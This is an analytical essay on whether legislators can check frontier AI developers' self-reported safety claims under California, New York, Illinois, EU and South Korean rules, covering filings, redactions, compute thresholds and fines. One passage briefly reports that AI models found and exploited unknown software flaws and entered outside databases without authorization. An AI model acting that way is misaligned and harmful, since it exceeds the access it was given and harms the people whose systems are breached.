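# What a Non-Expert Legislature Can Verify About Frontier AI Developers

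## What it means for a legislature to check an AI company's claim

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different uses. Several US states and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish or file accounts of how dangerous their models are. The US state laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also has over $500 million in yearly revenue.

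Most of what these companies file is self-assessment, a developer's own account of how dangerous its model is and how well it manages that danger. It comes mainly in two documents. One is a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state laws define these as foreseeable risks that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to write and implement a safety framework and publish it on its website, according to the bill page at CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state.

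The other document is the system card, a public report on a single model's tests, results and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, notes that companies cite these test results to support claims about a model's level of risk. It also finds little consistency in how much detail companies give about the tests.

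### Why the company knows more

The people who receive these documents are badly placed to judge them. Many state legislators serve part-time. Legislatures deal with hundreds or thousands of bills, and most members rely on shortcuts for most of them, as Lupia observes in slides on *The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). In California, reports of critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Legislature's analysis of SB 53 (2025). That office specializes in emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes and was not set up to examine neural networks.

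*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". It lists what a government body needs to make use of reports: the security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. An emergency-management office may well have the independence and some of the authority. Technical competence is harder to acquire, and Kolt and colleagues expect that governments will need a lot of time and talent to build it.

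The deficit starts with the question of whom the law covers. An official who wants to know whether a filing is missing must first know whether the company owed one, and the company holds the number that settles this. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, which reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that the large laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. On the same day Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published another internal measure, a curve of how well successive models predict text. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*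 (2026) that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data".

Anthropic introduces its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by saying, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company also says there that it plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Three kinds of check

"Verify" covers several different jobs, and they differ enormously in what they demand of the person doing them.

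A completeness check determines whether a required document exists, arrived on time and has every required part. A clerk can do it in an afternoon with the text of the law, the document and the date it arrived, without access to the company.

In a consistency check, the overseer compares a claim with the company's other statements or with records that someone else holds. This takes the skills of a careful auditor or journalist, who keeps old versions, compares dates and notices when a definition has changed. Some of the material is public. Contractors, cloud providers, employees or other agencies hold the rest, and the overseer may need legal power to get it.

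An accuracy check tests whether the claim is true of the model or the company. It takes more access and expertise than a legislator might guess. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that specialises in measuring what AI models can do, reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report with the company's cooperation. The section, on AI systems automating AI research, relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and internal monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that the reviewers received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

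### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes in its system card, "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found it below our High threshold." "High" is a level of danger that the company has defined in its own safety framework. The sentence contains five claims, and most readers will infer a sixth.

| Part of the claim | Kind of check | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
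| Was there a test? | Completeness for the entry in the card, consistency for the event | The card, then a dated record or a participant from outside |
| When? | Consistency | The test date, the release date and the version of the model that the testers used |
| By whom? | Consistency | The testers' names, and confirmation from any outside firm |
| Against which written threshold? | Completeness, then consistency | The framework in force on the test date, and its earlier versions |
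| With what result? | Consistency for the match between score and threshold, accuracy for the score | The score and the pass mark; for the score itself, the model, the questions and people able to run them |
| Does the result mean the model is safe? | Accuracy | All of the above, with expert judgement in biology and in AI testing |

The first four parts are questions about events and documents, so a legislator's aide can pursue them. The date matters because developers keep changing a model until release, so a test in March may be weak evidence about the version customers get in June. The threshold matters because the company wrote it and can change it. If "High" meant "gives meaningful help to a novice" in last year's framework and means "gives meaningful help to an expert" in this year's, the same model with the same score can go from above the threshold to below it. An aide who compared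 the two frameworks would see the change without knowing any biology.

If the company publishes both a test score and the pass mark, an aide can compare them. But only someone who reruns the test or watches it being run can tell whether the score is right, because the testers may have asked poor questions or failed to draw out what the model can do.

The last part goes beyond anything the company wrote. A result "below our High threshold" shows that a model is safe only if the test measures the real danger and the threshold is in the right place. A cautious company could therefore write the invented sentence honestly and still be wrong about the danger. Even good access may not settle whether the test and threshold are sound, because Bommasani and colleagues consider the field's scientific foundations immature and find that it lacks a "rigorous science of AI evaluation".

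### Patrols, alarms and believable experts

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem in Congress, which delegates decisions to agencies that know far more than its members do. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes three sources of information for a legislator. She can monitor the agency directly, which takes time and loses much of the benefit of delegating. She can rely on the agency's own report, though the agency may not want to share what it knows. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who may have an agenda. For an AI company, the equivalents are government inspection, self-assessment and outside scrutiny. The comparison is imperfect because a company does not work for the legislature or depend on it for a budget.

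The best-known distinction in this literature, from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), is between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In a police patrol, the legislature carries out regular inspections on its own initiative. In a fire alarm system, it makes complaining easy for affected outsiders and waits for them to do so. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, patrols involve reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, while alarm systems give citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court and help in acting together. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because others do the work of watching and the complaints that arrive concern matters voters care about. They concluded that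 Congress had not neglected oversight but was doing it in the way that took less of its own effort.

Alarms work only if somebody notices the problem. A business that loses a licence knows at once and has good reason to complain. But when an AI company runs its biological test on the wrong version of a model, nobody outside the company feels any immediate effect, and if the mistake ever causes harm, the complaint comes too late. The people who can raise an alarm about this kind of claim are mostly employees, contractors and a few outside researchers.

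Magazinnik also presents a later criticism from the political scientist Rachel Potter that agencies use procedure to constrain themselves in ways that suit them, rather than passively undergoing the procedures that legislatures design. A developer can do the same when it writes the threshold and then announces that it has met it.

Lupia and McCubbins use a small model to show when a listener without expertise can reasonably believe an expert. An informed speaker tells a legislator that a proposal is better or worse for her than the present policy, and may lie. With probability *v*, somebody reveals the truth before she decides, and a speaker caught in a lie faces a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for lying is therefore *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 10 and the chance of exposure is one in five, the expected penalty is 2. The legislator can then rule out any lie that would gain the speaker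 less than 2, but the speaker may still be lying if there is more to gain.

The model yields four conditions under which she can learn something:

- the speaker shares her interests;
- there is a real chance that someone will check the message;
- lying carries a penalty;
- she can see the speaker, or the agency behind the proposal, do something costly.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, she learns nothing, however much the speaker knows.

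The two scholars developed the idea further in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about voters. In the book, a person chooses competently if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. This standard also suits an overseer well. In the book's basic model, which has no penalties or checking, a listener has reason to follow advice only if she thinks the speaker more likely than not shares her interests, and if there is some chance that the speaker knows the answer.

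Lupia's slides describe a laboratory test of the theory. Subjects predicted coin tosses for a dollar per correct answer, with advice from another subject who might earn money when they were right or when they were wrong. In some trials, the experimenters added a penalty for lying or a chance that the advice would be verified. A large enough penalty or chance of verification made the advice worth following, even though the listener still knew nothing about the coin. However, the experimenter can look up the result of a coin toss, and no one can offer a similarly plain answer for the claim that "the model is safe".

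An AI developer easily passes the knowledge test. Shared interest is harder to judge, since the company presumably wants to avoid catastrophe but also wants to release its product, and a legislator cannot see which interest prevailed in a given decision. A statement that works against the speaker's interests deserves more weight than a reassuring one. McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's training figures had a competitive downside, and since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, which it expects would cover more of its own models. This is still not proof, because publishing the figures also let Anthropic advertise its belief that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

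That leaves checking and penalties, the two conditions a legislature can do most to create. Lupia and McCubbins suggest setting informed adversaries against each other, so that each fears the other will expose it. AI companies are adversaries, but McCandlish noted that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and rivals cannot expose a company without access to its internal information.

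A penalty also does not deter lying by itself. Its deterrent effect is the product of the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing a liar who is caught, and the size of the punishment, so a fine of any size has no effect if liars are never caught. An overseer can easily raise the chance of catching a lie about the date, the testers or the threshold in the invented claim by requiring details that someone outside the company can confirm or contradict. No such details exist for the claim that the model is safe, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company did not believe it.

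## What the laws make developers file, and who gets to see it

State laws now determine how many of a safety claim's checkable details, such as test dates and testers' names, a developer must write down. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but gives large developers until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

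The three state laws are closely related. Whole paragraphs of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match the Californian wording in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act were drafted separately from the state laws, and under both, nearly all the paperwork goes to a government office. Most of the European detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and the European Commission's AI Office receives the documents.

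| Filing | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Yearly review; changed version within 30 days | The company's own website | Yes | Trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything another law protects |
| Transparency report (all three states) | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The company's own website | Yes | Same grounds |
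| Summary of risks from internal use (all three states) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No | No rule |
| Critical safety incident report (all three states) | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. Imminent danger to life: 24 hours | The same agencies, plus the Attorney General in Illinois; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No | No rule |
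| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | The same agencies | Only a list of the companies that filed | No rule |
| Compliance audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | Website, agency and Attorney General | Summary and redacted copy | Same grounds as the framework |
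| Notice that a model meets the EU threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | Only a list of models | Trade secrets, in the published list |
| Safety framework (EU code) | Five business days after the company confirms it | AI Office | A summary, where managing the risk requires one | Nothing in the AI Office's copy; sensitive details in the summary |
| Model report (EU code) | By release, with a short extension in some cases | AI Office | A summary, on the same condition | In the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires |
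| Serious incident report (EU code) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | No rule |
| Results of risk management (South Korea) | Set by the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | No duty to publish | No rule |

### The documents on the company's website

SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) and the risks of the company's own use of its models. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording may give its officials slightly stronger grounds to object when a framework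 lacks detail.

California officials have very little to check these filings against. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A clerk can check that a filing covers the ten required topics, but a paragraph of generalities on each would probably pass.

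Every frontier developer's transparency report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

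In the earlier invented example, a developer claims that it tested its model for help with biological weapons and found it "below our High threshold". All three states would require a large developer to summarise the assessment and its result, and to disclose how far outsiders were involved. None requires the test date, the model version, the testers' names or the pass mark. The only date on the statutory list is the release date. The laws therefore make the company disclose its conclusion but let it decide whether to publish most of the details that an aide could check.

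Companies post both documents online but don't routinely send them to any official. New York's new office may change this, because the RAISE Act lets it consider rules requiring companies to send it their frameworks. For now, none of the three states' acts requires a company to keep old versions online, so an official who wants to compare this year's framework with last year's may need their own saved copy.

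The acts do help legislators track changes to a developer's framework. A large developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company raises its High threshold and explains that "the field has matured", an aide can ask what matured and when.

But the company decides which modifications are material, and it need not mark the changed passages. It also has 30 days to publish a material change. A developer could change a threshold on March 1, release a model under the new threshold on March 10 and publish the change on March 31. For those three weeks after the release, anyone comparing the model's transparency report with the published framework would be using an outdated version.

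A company that removes text from a published document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the original for five years. A lay reader can therefore compare reports over time and ask, for example, why a test score that was visible in one is a trade secret in the next. The justification may be vague, however, because the company has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows.

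None of the state acts gives an agency routine access to the unredacted originals, so the five-year retention rule mainly preserves evidence for a later investigation by someone with the power to demand it. In Illinois the outside auditor may see the unredacted versions, but the agency and the Attorney General can request the audit report only "with redactions".

Only Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which the act says is "to facilitate verification of model claims". If the files were consistent, one staff member could compare every company's summaries and see which ones omitted outside evaluators, or whether a test had disappeared between two models. But the act does not define the format or require common headings, and without common headings the comparison would still take a lot of manual work. A machine-readable format also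 doesn't make the reported scores more likely to be correct.

### The documents that stay with an agency

A company can use a powerful model internally well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and no transparency report is due until release. The laws therefore separately require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal from the public disclosure requirements among the late amendments made in response to the bill's opponents. Developers now keep the assessments themselves and send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know".

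Even checking whether a company has filed every required summary is hard here. By default, companies file one every three months. In California, a company can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. An outsider who does not know the schedule cannot tell whether a summary is late. The duty also covers "any assessment", so a company that files nothing for a quarter may have broken the law or may have made no assessment.

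Incident reports are the easiest filings for a lay official to read. They give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, on the reporting forms the agencies must set up, whether the model was in internal use. It is harder to check whether a report met its deadline. California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover the incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours from the moment they learn enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, and New York also counts from a formal determination. But the laws do not require the report to include the date of discovery, so a clerk who sees an incident dated May 1 and a report dated June 20 cannot tell whether the company reported late or discovered the incident late. An agency could fix this by asking for the date of discovery on its form.

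Developers don't have to report events outside the statutory definition. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) gives the example of a hack involving OpenAI that SB 53 did not cover.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. California's Legislature wrote in its act that publication "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a serious reason, since a report on how someone stole a model's weights might help another thief. But secrecy also keeps the report from the people most likely to notice an error in it, such as rivals, researchers and the company's former staff. A developer can therefore play down an incident in its report with little risk that an informed outsider will contradict it.

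New York's exemption from public disclosure may not cover internal-use reports. It refers to reports made "pursuant to" section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the cross-reference. Someone could conceivably argue in court that the reports are open to the public, although the act also requires the office to set up a confidential channel for them.

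If the federal government adopts equivalent incident-reporting rules, each state may let companies follow those instead of its own. New York would still get a copy of every incident report at the same time as the federal authorities, but California and Illinois may accept a federal scheme under which they receive nothing.

California appears to be hiring officials who know the subject to read these files. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, includes among its authors a researcher who has since moved from Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services. The guide still lists how to sort incident information as one of the design choices the state has to make. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public, which makes public reporting a rather weak warning system.

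### What reaches a legislator

A state legislator can read whatever the company has posted on its website, like anyone else. Beyond that, the laws guarantee the legislature only a yearly report from the agency, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

California's Office of Emergency Services starts sending these reports to the Legislature and the Governor on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General prepares a separate one on what employees have reported. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Both must also include any changes to the law that the agency recommends and other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois sends its report to the whole General Assembly. New York sends its report to the Governor and eight of the state's 213 legislators: the majority and minority leaders of both houses,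 and the chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each house.

All three states forbid the agency to include anything in its report that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few large developers, it is hard to keep them anonymous without removing most of the content. Suppose a legislator reads that there were "three incidents, two of them in internal use" in a year. The legislator cannot tell whether three companies had one each or one company had all three, which might be a reason to call a hearing.

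Agencies may pass on more, and here the states differ:

- In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send individual incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries.
- Illinois lets its agency and Attorney General send individual incident reports to the General Assembly, with the same caution. It does not mention internal-use summaries either.
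- New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act does not name the legislature among them, and whatever the office passes to another government body stays exempt from public disclosure.

In each state, the agency decides whether to share reports with legislators. A legislator has no right under these acts to a particular report, and may not know that it exists. A committee could still ask the agency how many filings were due, how many arrived and how many were late. The exemptions protect the reports themselves, and nothing in the acts expressly forbids an agency to share these counts. The committee could then check for itself whether any filings were missing, without seeing the confidential reports.

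New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and will require the agency to publish a list of the companies that have filed. A reader can then check which companies in the news are missing from the list. California has no such list.

### Europe and South Korea

European regulators receive much more than the American agencies do. Under the Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office its full framework and a report on each covered model. In the model report, the developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and include any reports from independent evaluators. It must also include random samples of what the testers asked and what the model answered, which let an expert official start checking accuracy from the paperwork alone.

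The code's rule on changes is also better for a lay reader. Each new version of the framework carries a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, so readers don't have to compare two long documents to find the changes. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms.

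The public sees less of these documents than in America. A signatory publishes a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require anyone to send the full documents to the European Parliament. A member of that parliament therefore has a weaker claim than a Californian legislator to read anything personally, although the European regulator is better informed. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

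South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies whose AI systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and to maintain a process for handling safety incidents. They submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides the submission's format. Large foreign companies file through a representative in the country. The Act does not require anyone to publish these results, so the public and the National Assembly depend on what the ministry chooses to release.

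### The number that decides who files

The duties in all three American laws apply to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, even though the original run alone is below the threshold.

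DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was under $500 million in the previous calendar year must produce the short transparency report and the incident reports, but not a framework or risk summaries. SB 53 originally set this threshold at $100 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would fall below the threshold, whatever it had built.

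An official can often check revenue against audited accounts or tax records. Training compute is much harder. Outsiders usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learned from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If it actually learned from 60 trillion tokens, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Developers often publish neither number, and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, so the outsider has to guess that computation separately.

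Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Suppose a company trains on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets useful work out of 40 percent of that capacity. The chips then perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A cloud provider's bills would show the number of chips and days, so they could in principle serve as a consistency check, though they would not show which model the chips were training.

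Even with the records, someone has to decide which computing counts. The state definitions do not mention the computing used to build a large model whose answers then help train a smaller one. A report on classifying and measuring training compute from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, includes a case study of such auxiliary models.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below the line. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to a passage of Kaplan's article that backslashN quotes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The same post reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The statutory count includes them too, so if the figure had left out a large part of the total, the laws might have covered the models even though Anthropic's figure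 was below the line.

As the acts are worded, a Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model. Anthropic could release it without a transparency report, would not have to cover it in the required framework, and would not have to report incidents involving it. California and Illinois "encourage" but do not require reports of such incidents, and New York's act does neither. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its duties apply only to such models. A company that has never crossed the threshold and is not trying to has no duties under the acts.

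Anthropic did not identify the models. A commenter in the same discussion guesses that the top models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several models in the Opus line used less. A California official deciding which Claude releases required a transparency report would also have to guess.

Anthropic publishes more than the laws require. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and a section on models other than the two at the centre of its analysis. But outsiders cannot tell a voluntary report from a compulsory one. If Anthropic or a competitor left a risk assessment out of its next system card, readers would not know whether the company had broken the law or stopped doing something optional. California's Legislature passed SB 53 partly because it found that voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient"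 across developers. Reporting is still voluntary for models below the laws' threshold.

The European threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives it as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Anthropic would therefore have to produce a model report for officials in Brussels on a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but California, where the company is based, would not require one. South Korea set its threshold at 10^26 operations and added further conditions.

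The drawback of a lower threshold is that officials have more filings to read. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Forecasts like theirs depend on outside estimates of training runs, and the Anthropic disclosure suggests that some of those estimates are too high. But even 103 models would give an emergency-management office a lot to read.

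California's Legislature foresaw that the definition would age. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, and it also reached some models below the compute threshold. Late amendments removed both provisions and instead required the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify the result. The state announced further plans on November 18, 2026, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

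A threshold that meets one of these criteria tends to fall short on another. A compute threshold is simple and lets a developer plan ahead, but outsiders cannot check it. Revenue is easier to check but has little to do with danger. A threshold based on what the model can do would track danger most closely, but nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, and the developer usually runs the tests. Kaplan discusses measuring how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, but that number is also internal to the developer and, unlike the statutory compute count, leaves out reinforcement learning.

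New York's office and the Illinois agency decide what goes into their disclosure statements, so either could require each model's training compute, the number of chips, the dates of the training run and the name of the data centre's owner, who could then confirm or contradict the company's account. But only companies that already consider themselves large frontier developers file the statement. To reach a company that believes, or claims to believe, that all its models fall below 10^26, a legislature would probably have to require compute figures from developers well below that threshold.

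## The case for published self-assessments backed by fines

The companies write nearly all of these filings about themselves. Defenders of the laws accept that as long as anyone can read the main documents and a company can be fined for a false statement. The idea has spread quickly, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds "signs of an emerging consensus" on safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

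California adopted this approach after a more ambitious bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of academics for advice. The group published the California Report in June 2025. SB 53 then turned the report's recommendations into law through what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called "a very light-touch approach". Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

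### Why let companies write their own rules

In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with AI. Such rules do work in building codes, which govern things like stairs that change little from one decade to the next. Bommasani and colleagues note that California caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and that building codes reached their present balance through a lot of trial and error.

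A similar number for AI would have quickly become outdated. In June 2025 the California Report listed multi-day programming and research projects among the tasks that models could not do alone. It also described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking as growing but unclear. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues had reported that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without authorization. Legislators who listed required tests in June 2025 might well have missed what mattered a year later.

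The other main argument is that the companies know the most about their own models, and there is some evidence that they report bad news. Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on system cards to argue that the dangers had grown in early 2025. Anthropic had warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and added them to Claude Opus 4 that May. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The companies published all this voluntarily, though readers could not tell what they had left out.

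Voluntary publication was also patchy. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed, the average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about how developers reduced those risks. Companies already produce much of this material for their own use, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that requiring them to share it would cost fairly little.

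Publication can be useful even if it never exposes a lie. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those who wait may act too late. Published frameworks and test results give them evidence for the next law, which is why Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for later policy. For example, legislators might learn from the filings that no two companies define a dangerous model in the same way.

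However, the view's leading proponents do not think publication is enough. The California Report calls transparency "necessary but insufficient", and two of its three main historical cases are about companies that knew the truth and told the public something else. Tobacco companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, even though their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that someone independent has to verify what a company says. Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

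Scott Singer was a lead writer of both of these reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second, so they are not entirely separate endorsements. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Bailey's report comes from a different institution and reaches a similar starting point.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. The laws change this with three duties, which the Illinois General Assembly sets out in one section of its act. A large developer must publish a framework, must "comply with" it, and must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows the framework.

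The duty to comply helps a non-expert most. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside firm will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before release, then releases a model without that test. A prosecutor has to prove that the company made the promise and broke it, but not that the model was dangerous, so the judge does not need to understand biology or AI.

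The ban on false statements is broader because it also covers statements outside the required documents. If the chief executive falsely tells a legislative committee that outsiders tested the model, that can be a violation even if the framework never promised outside testing. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors. Getting a test date wrong by one day would probably not count, but naming the wrong version of the model might.

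In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue over these violations. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same maximums, while California's is $1 million per violation. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois act, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

The Illinois ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the act's penalties section covers only large ones. A smaller developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about catastrophic risk from its model would break the act without facing a fine under it.

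### What a million dollars deters

The fines are small for companies of this size. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the probability that a company that lies ends up paying it, and *G* what the company gains by lying. If the company cares only about money and has nothing else to lose, the fine deters it when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

This is the expected penalty from Lupia and McCubbins's model, expressed in dollars. If *F* is $1 million and *p* is 0.2, the fine deters lies worth up to $200,000. A probability of 0.2 is not especially pessimistic, because somebody has to notice the lie, the Attorney General has to sue, and the state has to win. If these steps have chances of 50, 60 and 70 percent, *p* is 0.21.

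The smallest "large" developer has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so $200,000 is about three and a half hours of sales. Total revenue overstates the gain from lying, because a company that delays a new model can still sell its old ones. Suppose a new model raises revenue by 5 percent, and lying lets the company avoid a delay for more testing. The table shows the longest delay the company would accept rather than lie, ignoring its costs.

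| Maximum fine | Chance of paying it | Largest gain deterred | Delay, at $500 million in revenue | Delay, at $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $200,000 | 2.9 days | 1.8 hours |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | 15 days | 9 hours |
| $3 million | 20% | $600,000 | 9 days | 5 hours |
| $3 million | 100% | $3 million | 44 days | 26 hours |

On these assumptions, the first fine would not make the larger company wait one day for better test results, even if the company were certain to pay it. A court can also impose less than the maximum.

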